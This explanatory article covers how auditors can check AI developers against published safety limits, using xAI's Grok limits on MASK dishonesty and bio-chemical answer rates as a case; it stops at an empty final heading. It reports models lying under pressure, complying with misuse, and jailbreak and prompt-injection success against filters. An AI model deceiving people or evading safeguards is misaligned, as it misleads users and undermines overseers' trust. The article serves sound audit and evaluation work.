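# Pass-rate thresholds and non-compliance lines in audits of AI developers

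## What it means to audit an AI developer against a published metric

Companies that build large AI models publish numbers about how those models behave. One is the answer rate, the share of prohibited requests (for help making a nerve agent, say) that a model answers instead of refusing. The answer rate is a safety metric, which is a number computed from a model's behaviour by a stated procedure and offered as evidence about the model's safety. A few developers also publish a limit that the number must stay within. An outsider can then audit the developer against the published metric by testing the model, comparing its score with the limit and reporting publicly whether the developer stayed within the limit.

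In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, which it links to its commitments under a voluntary White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Yet Krywko wrote in September, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of these companies involves.

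### Audits, evaluations and rankings

People use the vocabulary of auditing loosely. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), treats assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related activities. This is harmless for many purposes, but not when somebody has to decide whether a developer has failed.

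In an audit, an independent party compares evidence with stated criteria and reports the result. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reproduces a similar definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in a glossary entry, ERA's *Audit*. It describes an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it fulfils the audit criteria. A companion entry, ERA's *Audit evidence*, limits evidence to verifiable information relevant to the criteria, so an engineer's assurance that the filters work well does not count unless there is a way to check it.

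Under ISO's definition of independence, auditors must not be responsible for what they audit, so a company's internal audit department can qualify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for a stricter arrangement, in which third parties have deep access to information that the company does not publish. For a published limit, an outside audit is the one worth having, because the developer has usually computed its own score already and the doubt is whether to believe it.

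An evaluation produces a score and stops there. "The system answered 3.8 per cent of prohibited requests" is the result of an evaluation, and nothing follows from it about whether the developer did anything wrong. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it. In that sense every audit contains an evaluation, because the auditor needs a score from somewhere.)

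New York City's Local Law 144 shows how easily measuring a system can be confused with auditing it. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, counts the law among the first concrete regulations to require independent audits of algorithms. Providers of automated hiring tools must commission a measurement of each tool's impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one demographic group divided by the rate for the group that the tool favours most. The law does not set a threshold for that ratio. A ratio of 0.62 looks bad, but it is a failure only against a threshold, and the familiar one of 80 per cent comes from disparate-impact testing in employment generally. Research on AI audits has a similar gap. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of audits that examine whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5 per cent of the studies referred to an established standard or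 certification. It concluded that these audits resemble evaluations more closely than formal audits.

A ranking orders systems by score but does not show whether any of them is good enough. If five assistants answer 6, 8, 9, 14 and 22 per cent of prohibited requests, the first ranks highest but still fails a limit of 5 per cent. If all five answered fewer than 3 per cent, even the lowest-ranked would pass.

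### One invented system, from metric to report

A hypothetical developer sells a chat assistant and has publicly promised that it will answer no more than 1 in 20 prohibited requests. An auditor sends the assistant 1,000 such requests. It answers 38 and refuses the rest.

The metric is the answer rate, which here is 38 out of 1,000, or 3.8 per cent. The threshold is the value the system has to meet, in this case a maximum failure rate of 5 per cent, or 50 answers on this test. The developer could have stated the same promise as a minimum pass rate of 95 per cent, and the assistant would have scored 96.2 per cent. Nobody should choose the threshold after seeing the score, because anyone who knows the rate is 3.8 per cent can produce a pass by setting the threshold at 4 per cent or a fail by setting it at 3. Bogen recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range, or the result that would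 cause concern, before they run the test.

The audit also needs a decision rule, which turns the score and its uncertainty into a pass, a fail or a "not shown". The assistant's score of 3.8 per cent comes from a sample of 1,000 of the requests that people might send, and a different thousand would have given a somewhat different count. A conventional 95 per cent confidence interval around 38 in 1,000 runs from about 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. The assistant passes if the rule compares only the score with the 5 per cent limit, but the result is "not shown" if the whole interval has to lie below the limit, because its upper end is above 5. Both rules are defensible, so the choice between them also has to be made before the test. The invented developer's policy specifies comparing only the score.

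The promise applies only to the systems within its scope. For an auditor, a system is a model together with its prompts, filters, tools and conditions of release, and the same model can behave quite differently when these change. The promise might cover only the consumer app, where a filter screens every reply, while the developer also sells the bare model to other software companies. If the bare model answered 90 of the 1,000 requests, its 9 per cent rate would be far over the limit, which would interest the companies that buy it, but it would not breach the promise.

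The threshold, decision rule and scope together set the non-compliance line, the point at which an auditor records a breach. For this assistant, the line falls between the 50th answer and the 51st, on the consumer app, by the bare score. Small changes in wording can move the line. If the developer had promised "fewer than 1 in 20", the 50th answer would already have been a breach. A developer that publishes "5 per cent" with no rule and no scope has a threshold but no line, so the two sides will have to argue about where the line was after the result is in, when each knows which position suits it.

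A finding is the auditor's result on one criterion. Here, the finding would be roughly that the tested version of the consumer app met the threshold because it answered 38 of 1,000 prohibited requests, against a limit of 50. The report presents the findings and explains how the auditor got the evidence, what fell outside the scope, and how much the auditor had to take on the developer's word (Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for this). A pass means only that one system met one threshold in one test.

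### Capability thresholds

The word "threshold" has a second meaning in AI policy, and an auditor who confuses the two will record breaches that never happened. Many large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit severe risks such as help with biological weapons. The thresholds in these frameworks are mostly capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that oblige the developer to add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests frontier models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Amazon's wording is typical in that when evaluations show that a model has crossed one of the company's critical thresholds, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". OpenAI's framework has two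 tiers, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

A developer breaches its commitment when its model crosses a capability threshold without the promised safeguards. Crossing the threshold is not a failure in itself, since more capable models will tend to do so. Suppose the invented developer's framework requires a specialised filter, before release, on any model that scores above 60 per cent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, and the new model scores 71. The auditor should confirm that the model is over the threshold and then find out whether the filter was running on release day. The developer complied only if it was. An auditor who treats 60 as a maximum would wrongly record a breach even if the filter was running.

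A developer can also go wrong earlier, by never running the test. An untested model has no record of crossing a threshold, so the auditor has to check that the evaluations took place when the framework called for them. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain some commitment on timing or frequency.

Most frameworks give an auditor few definite criteria for judging safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk, and Amazon's must be "appropriate". Microsoft defends qualitative capability thresholds on the ground that they leave useful flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still developing. That may be a fair account of the science, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same filter was appropriate and have no way to settle it. A safeguard has a definite point of failure only when the framework attaches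 a number to it, such as an answer rate with the filter switched on. METR identifies xAI's and Magic's policies as unusual in how heavily they emphasise quantitative benchmarks.

State law also uses "threshold" in the capability sense. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to assess whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". California's law has nearly identical wording. A developer can meet that requirement without publishing a maximum failure rate for its systems.

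### Who sets the criteria

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) accept several sources of audit criteria, including published standards, statutes and regulations, and the organisation's own policies. Checking a company against its own promises is therefore a normal kind of audit, and Illinois has chosen it for AI developers. Under the act, the developer writes its own framework, defines its own thresholds and must comply with what it wrote. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's requirements. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the purpose of the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

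Auditing a developer against its own published metric is a weaker test than it sounds, because a developer can meet a limit that is too lax. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which establishes whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is good enough for the risk. Suppose one developer commits to answering no more than 2 per cent of prohibited requests, and another commits to no more than 10 per cent. If the first scores 3.8 per cent and the second scores 9, only the first is in breach, although the second's system answers more than twice the share of prohibited requests. An audit regime that checks only compliance therefore penalises the developer with the stricter limit and gives every developer a reason to set a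 looser one next year.

There is still a case for letting developers design their own risk practices first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, points out that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that governments which respond too early risk entrenching ineffective policies. In the approach it describes, companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, government bodies verify it, and better rules can come later. That seems right, since an auditor can check whether a company has kept a numerical commitment, and where no outside standard exists, that commitment may be the only specific criterion available. But the argument supports these audits as a way of gathering evidence, and gives no reason to conclude from a pass that the limit was strict enough.

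One solution is to audit the company's declared threshold as well as its system. The EU AI Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness without giving a number, and *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes two checks to address this. The measured pass rate must clear the threshold the company declared, and that threshold must clear an outside floor, such as a published benchmark or an official standard. Suppose the outside floor for the invented assistant is 98 per cent. Its measured pass rate of 96.2 per cent passes the first check because it is above the declared 95, but the declared threshold fails the second because it is below 98.

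Someone then has to set the minimum standard. A regulator can do this through a rule or a negotiated agreement. In 2022 the US Department of Justice settled a case against Meta over discriminatory housing advertisements. According to Bogen, Meta had to engage a third-party reviewer to verify that its ad delivery system complied with metrics set out in the settlement. Meta had a hand in those metrics but could not loosen them on its own afterwards. A standards body could set the minimum for a whole industry, though none has yet produced an accepted standard for audits of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". Audits could then go ahead before the standards bodies act, but there is a risk in having the auditor both write the test and mark it. Fixing the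 criteria in writing before the test reduces that risk, but doesn't prevent an auditor from setting an easy test to please a paying client.

A criterion written by an outsider can also be undemanding. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. The auditing standard is open enough to interpretation that an audit can arguably comply with it without achieving what the standard's writers intended. The paper connects this with "audit washing", in which an inadequate audit gives a system unearned credibility.

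## How xAI's published limits worked from 2025 to 2026

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, is one of the few AI developers to have published numerical limits that its systems had to meet before release. The limits lasted a little over ten months. In that time one model missed a limit by more than 20 percentage points and another met it by a single point. xAI then issued a new framework with neither number in it.

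### Two limits and an early breach

xAI (2025) set the limits in its Risk Management Framework, dated 20 August. One covered help with biological and chemical weapons. xAI had worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on an internal benchmark of biology and chemistry queries, some benign and some restricted. Its criterion for deploying a system was an answer rate below 1 in 20 on the restricted queries. The subjects that the framework restricts include evading export controls on laboratory equipment and producing certain dangerous pathogens.

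xAI's other limit, on lying, required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. xAI reasoned that a tendency to deceive may make it harder for people to keep control of an AI system. It planned to add thresholds on other benchmarks later.

xAI's main model at the time, Grok 4, was already inside the second limit, with a dishonesty rate of 43 per cent. (Developers report such results in a model card or system card, a document that accompanies a release. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the same date as the framework.)

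Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for a model designed to write software. The model's dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9 per cent, 22 points over the limit. MASK has 1,000 questions, which gives a sampling error of about 3 points either way, too small to explain the excess. xAI acknowledged in the card that the rate was higher than Grok 4's but did not mention the limit.

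xAI gave two main reasons for seeing no serious concern. It expected customers to use the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk low because the model had weaker dual-use abilities than Grok 4, meaning abilities that can serve harmful as well as legitimate ends. On a set of hacking challenges, for instance, Grok Code Fast 1 succeeded 22.5 per cent of the time and Grok 4 43 per cent. This second reason has some support in the framework, where xAI had argued that many scenarios for losing control of an AI system assume strong hacking abilities. A model that lies but hacks poorly is presumably less dangerous than one that does both well.

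Critics replied that the criterion had no exemption for a model's purpose or abilities. The Information reported the breach after it was pointed out by AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety practices. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". The wording of the criterion supports the critics, since it applies to "system deployment" without qualification. The argument from intended use is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the card, where xAI wrote that it ran the same safety tests as on Grok 4 because people could use the model for general chat through its API.

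xAI had a better defence available. The last section of xAI's framework allowed that, for some types of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark had identified. A coding model for business customers could arguably be such a release. But the example in the framework is a model with dangerous hacking abilities that goes only to trusted parties, for use in defence, which is a long way from a coding assistant on general sale. And in the card xAI argued that the risk was low, without claiming that any benefit outweighed it. An auditor should therefore record that Grok Code Fast 1 missed the criterion, and note that the framework contained an exception which xAI did not invoke.

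It is unknown whether the model met the other limit. xAI reported an answer rate of zero on a general refusal test covering serious crimes from child exploitation to ransomware, even when testers added jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards). The model carried out 17 per cent of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark for models that use software tools. Neither test is the restricted biology and chemistry benchmark that the limit applies to.

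The zero is weak evidence about that benchmark, even though chemical and biological weapons were among the crimes in the refusal test. xAI had trained the model to refuse requests that showed a clear intention to commit such crimes and to answer the rest. A technical question about growing a pathogen, with no mention of an attack, might well be one it was trained to answer. A separate filter would then have to stop it, and the card has no figure for how often the filter worked, so the right finding on this criterion is "not shown".

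### Grok 4.1 and a figure that is easy to misread

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, has results that bear on both limits. The MASK result is 0.49 for the version of the model that reasons before it responds, and 0.46 for the version that responds directly. It is easy to take these for honesty scores. In the text of the card xAI defines an honesty score, which is 1 minus the rate of lying, and then refers readers to a table that has no MASK results in it. The results are in a different table, where the label is "dishonesty rate".

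The 0.49 is a dishonesty rate, so both versions of Grok 4.1 met xAI's limit of 50 per cent, though a margin of one point is small enough for sampling error to matter. If 0.49 were the honesty score, the dishonesty rate would be 51 per cent and xAI would have broken its limit a second time. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* also treats the figures as rates of deception, and notes that both are higher than Grok 4's 43 per cent. xAI wrote in the model card that honesty training had lowered the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies, but that can be true only in comparison with the same model before the training, because the rate had risen since Grok 4.

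For the biology and chemistry limit, xAI reported how often restricted requests got past its input filter, which screens requests before the model answers them. The filter missed 3 per cent of the biology requests and none of the chemistry requests. The system cannot answer a blocked request, so its answer rate cannot exceed the filter's miss rate. Grok 4.1 therefore met the limit on plain requests if xAI used the benchmark named in the framework, but the card mentions only "an internal dataset".

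The filter did much worse against prompt injection, in which the tester adds text meant to trick it, missing 20 per cent of the biology requests and 12 per cent of the chemistry requests. Both figures are far above the limit of 1 in 20, but they don't prove a breach, because the model may have refused some of the requests the filter missed, and the framework does not specify whether requests with prompt injection count towards the limit. An outsider could have determined whether there was a breach if the framework had specified this and the table had shown how many of the missed requests the model refused.

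In the card's general refusal test, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 answered 7 per cent of harmful requests. This was not a breach, because xAI's limit of 1 in 20 applied only to restricted biology and chemistry queries. xAI also disclosed that, because of an error, the refusal results in its previous cards came only from English prompts, although the test set contains six languages. The zero for Grok Code Fast 1 came from the same standard test, so it probably covers only English too.

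### The limits survive one revision and disappear in the next

On 30 December, xAI (2025) replaced its framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which it said complied with California's new transparency law for AI developers. The Information had described that law as requiring the largest companies to follow their own safety policies, so the framework's limits were now backed by law as well as by xAI's reputation. xAI kept both limits word for word. It also kept the exception for releases whose benefits outweigh the risks, and the plan to add further thresholds, though it had not yet added any. The revision came four months after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, but it neither exempted specialised models nor explained how the criterion applied to them.

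xAI's next card, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reports a dishonesty rate of 27 per cent, well under the limit. xAI compares this with Grok 4's 43 per cent and calls the new model "significantly more honest", which confirms that lower is better in the earlier figures too. But the 27 per cent comes from "a modified version" of MASK, and xAI did not explain the modification. The limit referred to MASK, so compliance is uncertain unless readers trust that the change did not make the test easier.

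The 27 per cent also covers only one of the model's two modes. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several agents working together, and xAI gave no MASK result for the second mode. It explained that MASK has to override the model's standing instructions, which interferes with the instructions to each agent. That is a fair reason for not running the test, but the criterion had no exception for modes that are hard to test. On restricted biology and chemistry, xAI wrote in the Grok 4.20 card that its filter refuses "almost all direct requests". The same sentence appears in the Grok 4.1 card, with a table of miss rates to support it. The Grok 4.20 card has no such table, so "almost all" could mean a miss rate of 3 per cent or 6 per cent.

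xAI (2026) then issued a new version of the framework, effective 30 June, and both limits were gone. The document does not mention MASK and has no maximum answer rate. xAI now decides whether a risk is acceptable by reviewing "risk tiers", which it does not define, and by making "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It gives no reason in the document for removing the numbers.

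In other respects the June version is more serious. xAI added hacking and harmful manipulation to its main risk categories, committed to a full assessment at least once a year, and made evaluation a precondition of public release. It also removed the exception for releases whose benefits outweigh their risks, and promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Relying on judgement has some merit too. A fixed limit on a flawed benchmark will sometimes fail a harmless model or pass a dangerous one, and someone who weighs all the evidence can notice the flaw. But none of this required xAI to give up numerical limits altogether, since a company that has lost confidence in one benchmark can pick a better one and publish a limit for that.

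Two weeks later xAI, by then also trading as SpaceXAI, made the honesty test's new status explicit. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, described the MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The model's dishonesty rate was 0.67 per cent on a version called MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This may well be a better measure of lying, but its result can't be compared with the earlier 49 or 27 per cent to work out how much more honest Grok had become.

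xAI's reporting on weapons improved once the limit had gone. With all its safeguards switched on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9 per cent of dangerous biology queries and 96.7 per cent of dangerous chemistry queries. That leaves failure rates of 2.1 and 3.3 per cent, both inside the old limit of 1 in 20 if the queries were comparable. These figures cover the whole system, which is what the limit had called for, and neither the Grok Code Fast 1 card nor the Grok 4.20 card has anything equivalent.

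### What an outsider could and could not establish

In August 2025, anyone with the framework and the model card could see that 71.9 per cent was over the limit, without access to the model or help from xAI. Much of the rest of the framework could not be checked. For example, xAI stated that its models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings, but an outsider had no way to tell what would count as a high level.

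xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published on 12 August and revised five days later, reports that the model's dual-use knowledge was below the safety thresholds in the company's framework. It cites the framework's June version, whose public text does not state those thresholds. They would in any case be capability thresholds, not maximum failure rates. The card also reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90 per cent on MASK-Rectified, nearly three times the figure for Grok 4.5. The rate is still low, but xAI no longer publishes a level at which it would count as too high.

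Even while the limits were in force, they gave an auditor little basis for saying what should follow from a breach. The August framework listed steps that xAI might take against an imminent threat, such as revoking accounts or shutting a system down. It listed no steps for a system that missed an acceptance criterion, so it did not require xAI to delay the release, retest the model or publish an explanation. xAI did promise to review its own adherence regularly and to let employees report lapses anonymously, but both processes are internal.

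Nothing in the framework stopped xAI from withdrawing the limits. xAI had reserved the right to revise the document from the start, as most developers do, with good reason in a field that changes this quickly. The release date of a model therefore decides which criteria an auditor can apply, even under a law that holds developers to their own frameworks. Grok 4.20 came out under the December framework and had two numerical limits to meet. Grok 4.5 came out two weeks after the June framework took effect, when a MASK score of 71.9 per cent would not have broken any published limit.

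## What a safety metric must specify before it can be audited

xAI's limit on dishonesty consisted of a percentage and the name of a benchmark. That was enough to catch a model that missed by 22 points. It is less use for a result like Grok 4.1's 49 per cent, because two competent auditors could run the same benchmark on the same model and get scores on either side of 50. To get the same score they would have to agree on eight things, listed here with the entries that the invented chat assistant's developer might publish.

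| What to specify | Entry for the invented assistant |
|---|---|
| Test items and version | The 1,000 requests in version 2 of the list, all in English |
| System configuration | The consumer app as released on 1 March, with its standard instructions |
| Safeguards on or off | All filters on |
| Attack effort | Plain requests, no jailbreaks |
| Number of attempts | One per request |
| Grader and its error rate | A named model with fixed instructions; staff check 300 of its verdicts |
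| Denominator | All 1,000 requests, including any that get an unclear reply |
| How results combine | One rate for the whole list, with no weighting by topic |

If the developer leaves an entry blank, whoever runs the test has to fill it in, and the choice can decide the result.

### How MASK scores lying

xAI bases its limit on MASK, a benchmark that defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes, made so that someone else will accept it as true (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, *The MASK Benchmark*, 2025). The tester therefore has to establish what a model believes before judging whether it lied.

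Each question concerns a simple proposition, for example that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The tester asks the model about it three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, or the model doesn't know, it counts as having "no belief" on that question.

In a separate conversation, the tester sends a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to state something false. It might ask for a press statement on behalf of an organisation that the true figure would embarrass. A grading model reads all the replies and records which version of the proposition each one commits to. A program then compares the reply under pressure with the model's belief, and the model has lied if the two differ. A model that believes the poverty rate was 3 per cent and states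 this under pressure is honest, even if that figure is wrong. One of the six types of question skips the belief step because the prompt itself supplies the facts.

Ren and colleagues count a question as neither honest nor a lie if the model had no belief about the answer or avoided answering under pressure. They record these two cases separately but keep both in the denominator, so the dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the number of all questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lied on 44.5 per cent of the questions and was honest on 21.8 per cent, with 33.7 per cent in neither group, so it would have met a limit of 50 per cent. If the denominator includes only the questions on which it lied or told the truth, the rate is 44.5 out of 66.3, or 67 per cent, and the model fails the same limit on the same replies.

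In the comments on the team's forum post, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader argued for the narrower denominator. The reader said that dodging a question is not obviously dishonest, and that the wider denominator makes small models look better than they should because these models often have no belief to contradict. One of the benchmark's creators defended the wider denominator, replying that a model that dodges every question should score zero for lying, but conceded that MASK also counts lies of omission as evasion.

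An appendix to the paper offers a compromise metric that drops the "no belief" questions and keeps the evasions. The paper calls this metric and the main one "equally valid", but raises the concern that dropping different questions for each model would make comparisons unfair. That concern matters less in an audit, which compares each model with a limit. The auditor can use any of the three metrics as long as someone chose it in advance.

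The compromise could make Grok 4.1 fail xAI's limit, which required a rate below 50 per cent. A rate of 49 per cent is about 490 lies in 1,000 questions. If the model had no belief on just 20 of them, dropping those would leave 490 lies in 980 questions, or exactly 50 per cent. The definition in xAI's own card counts all questions, so under it the rate remains 49 per cent. The card does not give the number of "no belief" questions, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate without them.

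### What else moves the score

A single benchmark name can refer to several sets of questions. Ren and colleagues reported results on 1,500 MASK questions. They released 1,000 and held back 500 to check whether developers were fitting their models to the public ones. xAI used a set of 1,000. Scale AI, which helped to build MASK, bases its leaderboard on a private portion. A model could score differently on each set even if every score were measured correctly.

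xAI has published two different scores for the same model, Grok 4, on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory work. The Grok 4.1 card gives its accuracy as 60 per cent, and the Grok 4.20 card gives it as 55 per cent. xAI used only text questions for the earlier card and mentions no such restriction in the later one, which may explain the gap. The cards also report 61 per cent for Grok 4.1 and 54 per cent for Grok 4.20. A reader comparing those two scores would conclude that virology skill had dropped between the models, when most of the drop could have come from a change in the questions.

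How a model is configured can affect its score more than the test items do. In xAI's automated audit of how readily its models cooperate with misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 18 per cent of the scenarios where it acted as an agent. The figure rose to 32 per cent when the system prompt (the standing instructions that a business customer can write) encouraged misuse. The same change made no difference to Grok 4 and lowered Grok 4.1's rate from 24 to 20 per cent, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction for it. In a study by Ren and colleagues, adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of one small model, Llama-2-7B, by 12.2 per cent.

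A safety metric must also specify how much effort testers put into attacking the system and what kind of attack they use. xAI tested Grok 4.6 with a standard set of jailbreaks and got disallowed help 0.04 per cent of the time, down from 0.73 per cent for Grok 4.5. On a different set, StrongREJECT, the new model's rate was 3.9 per cent, up from 1.5. With these results, a developer that had promised "no more than 1 per cent under attack" could truthfully report a pass if it used the first set, but would have to report a failure if it used the second.

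Comparing results with and without an attack can also mislead, because the two may have different denominators. Grok 4.1 answered 7 per cent of harmful requests when testers sent them plainly, but only 2 per cent when they added a jailbreak. The second figure is probably lower because, by xAI's description, that test measures whether a jailbreak makes the model answer requests it "previously would have refused". If the 2 per cent is a share of those requests alone, a user who tried both approaches would have got answers to about 9 per cent of the full list.

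Repeated attempts raise a failure rate when a single failure counts. Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied at least once. GPT-4o's rate rose from 44.5 to 63.0 per cent, again crossing a limit of 50. The auditor can't calculate the second figure from the first. If every run had an independent 44.5 per cent chance of a lie, ten runs would have produced at least one lie on 99.7 per cent of the questions. The measured rate is far lower because the model tends to lie on the same questions each time. An attacker can usually try again, so for prohibited requests a rate based on one attempt will tend to understate the risk.

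### Several rates for one system

xAI's card for Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model at the centre of the 2025 dispute, shows how little a phrase like "answers harmful requests" pins down. The zero on xAI's refusal test came from single chat messages, and the 17 per cent on AgentHarm from tasks in which the model has tools. On a third test, AgentDojo, attackers succeeded 26.9 per cent of the time. This last test counts a different event, since the attacker is trying to divert the model from a legitimate task to a malicious one, such as leaking private data. It deserves a metric of its own.

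Two later models show that the tests can also disagree about which system is safer.

| Failure rate, per cent | Refusal test | AgentHarm | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 0 | 17.0 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning version | 7 | 14 | 5 |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 0 | 30 | 33 |

Grok 4.1 has the worst result on the chat test, at 7 per cent, and the best on the other two. Some of that 7 per cent may come from the extra languages that xAI had mistakenly left out of earlier tests, but that does not explain why Grok 4.20 did so much worse with tools than in conversation.

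Suppose that a developer with Grok Code Fast 1's results had promised to answer no more than 5 per cent of harmful requests, and that both the chat test and AgentHarm counted. If the auditor averaged the two rates, the result would be 8.5 per cent and the model would fail. If the auditor instead pooled 3,000 chat requests with 200 agent tasks (sizes invented for the example), the model would have complied with 34 of 3,200 items, or 1.1 per cent, and would pass. Pooling can therefore hide poor results on a small, hard test behind good results on a large, easy one. A better rule would set a separate threshold for each setting and require the system to meet all of them.

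### Scores before and after safeguards

A test with the safeguards on measures what an ordinary user can get from a system, while a test with them off measures what someone who has bypassed them can get. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish both results. People bypass safeguards by jailbreaking a model, retraining it through services that let customers do so, or stealing it.

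Researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI compared four models that were prominent at the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's chemistry knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice questions mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that a would-be weapon maker might send, and kept the 39 that a filter model classed as unsafe. Another model graded how often each of the four complied.

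| Model | Chemistry accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The knowledge scores alone do not distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and the compliance rates alone do not distinguish o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Using both measures shows that OpenAI needed better safeguards on GPT-4o, while for o1 it was more urgent to prevent anyone from stealing the model or removing its existing safeguards.

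Those conclusions depend on the cut-offs, which the researchers set at 60 per cent for knowledge and 20 per cent for compliance. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary for general readers, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call these "arbitrary benchmarks" with no formal risk assessment behind them. With a knowledge cut-off of 80 per cent, all four models would have been acceptable on that measure, and GPT-4o's compliance would have been mainly a warning about its successors. The evidence is also thin, because a compliance rate of 10 to 15 per cent on 39 requests is only four to six replies, and GPT-4o wrote the requests it then answered. The study illustrates well why both scores matter, but it does not prove that GPT-4o failed a safety standard.

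Bowen and colleagues accept that a model may be safe to release simply because it can't help with chemical weapons, however often it tries. But they point out that its refusal rate still shows whether the same safeguards would hold on a more capable model. The developer's commitment determines which score an auditor should use. A maximum answer rate applies to the system people use, with its safeguards on, while a capability threshold requires a test with them off, because a model that refuses questions will appear to know less than it does. For Grok 4.5, xAI reported a score of 65.5 per cent on the virology test from a run without safeguards, and refusal rates on weapons queries from runs with them.

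A metric measured with a model's safeguards off must also define "off". When Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers' reports in early 2025, they found that Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without stating how often it still refused. Meta had described some of its tests as "without guardrails", although the models in those tests still refused requests.

### When the grader is wrong

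Large tests produce too many replies for people to read, so developers usually have another model grade them, and that model makes mistakes. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 MASK examples by hand and found that the automatic grader's verdicts on lying matched theirs 86.4 per cent of the time.

The effect of a 13.6 per cent grading error rate depends on the direction of the errors. xAI gave no error rate for the grader that scored Grok 4.1 at 49 per cent dishonest, one point under the 50 per cent limit, but suppose it was about that accurate. The true dishonesty rate would be about 63 per cent if every error was a missed lie, and about 35 per cent if every error was a false accusation. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, so the true rate is probably much closer to 49 per cent, but a net error of just over one point could still put the model over the limit. For Grok Code Fast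 1, even if every error was a false accusation, the rate would only fall from 71.9 to 58.3 per cent, which is still over the limit.

At low failure rates a much better grader can still produce the wrong result. Let *p* be the true answer rate, *m* the share of real answers that the grader misses, and *f* the share of refusals that it wrongly marks as answers. Then:

measured rate = *p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

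Grading errors can cause a false fail, in which an audit fails a system whose true rate meets the threshold. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and a system answers 3 per cent of prohibited requests. If the grader misses 10 per cent of the answers and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the refusals, the measured rate is 2.7 plus 2.9, or 5.6 per cent. The system fails even though the grader was right about 97 per cent of the replies. Refusals far outnumber answers on a test like this, so a small error rate on refusals can add as much to the measured rate as the real failures do. Grading errors can also cause a false pass. If the system answers 6 per cent of requests and the grader misses a quarter of those answers without flagging any refusals, the measured rate is 4.5 per cent, and the system passes despite exceeding the limit.

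The specification should therefore give *m* and *f* separately, instead of a single figure for agreement, and base both on replies that people have checked. The auditor can then invert the formula to calculate a rate close to the true one. This correction can only be as accurate as the human labels, and where the grader's errors could exceed the margin to the threshold, people should read the disputed replies themselves.

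### When the test items are faulty

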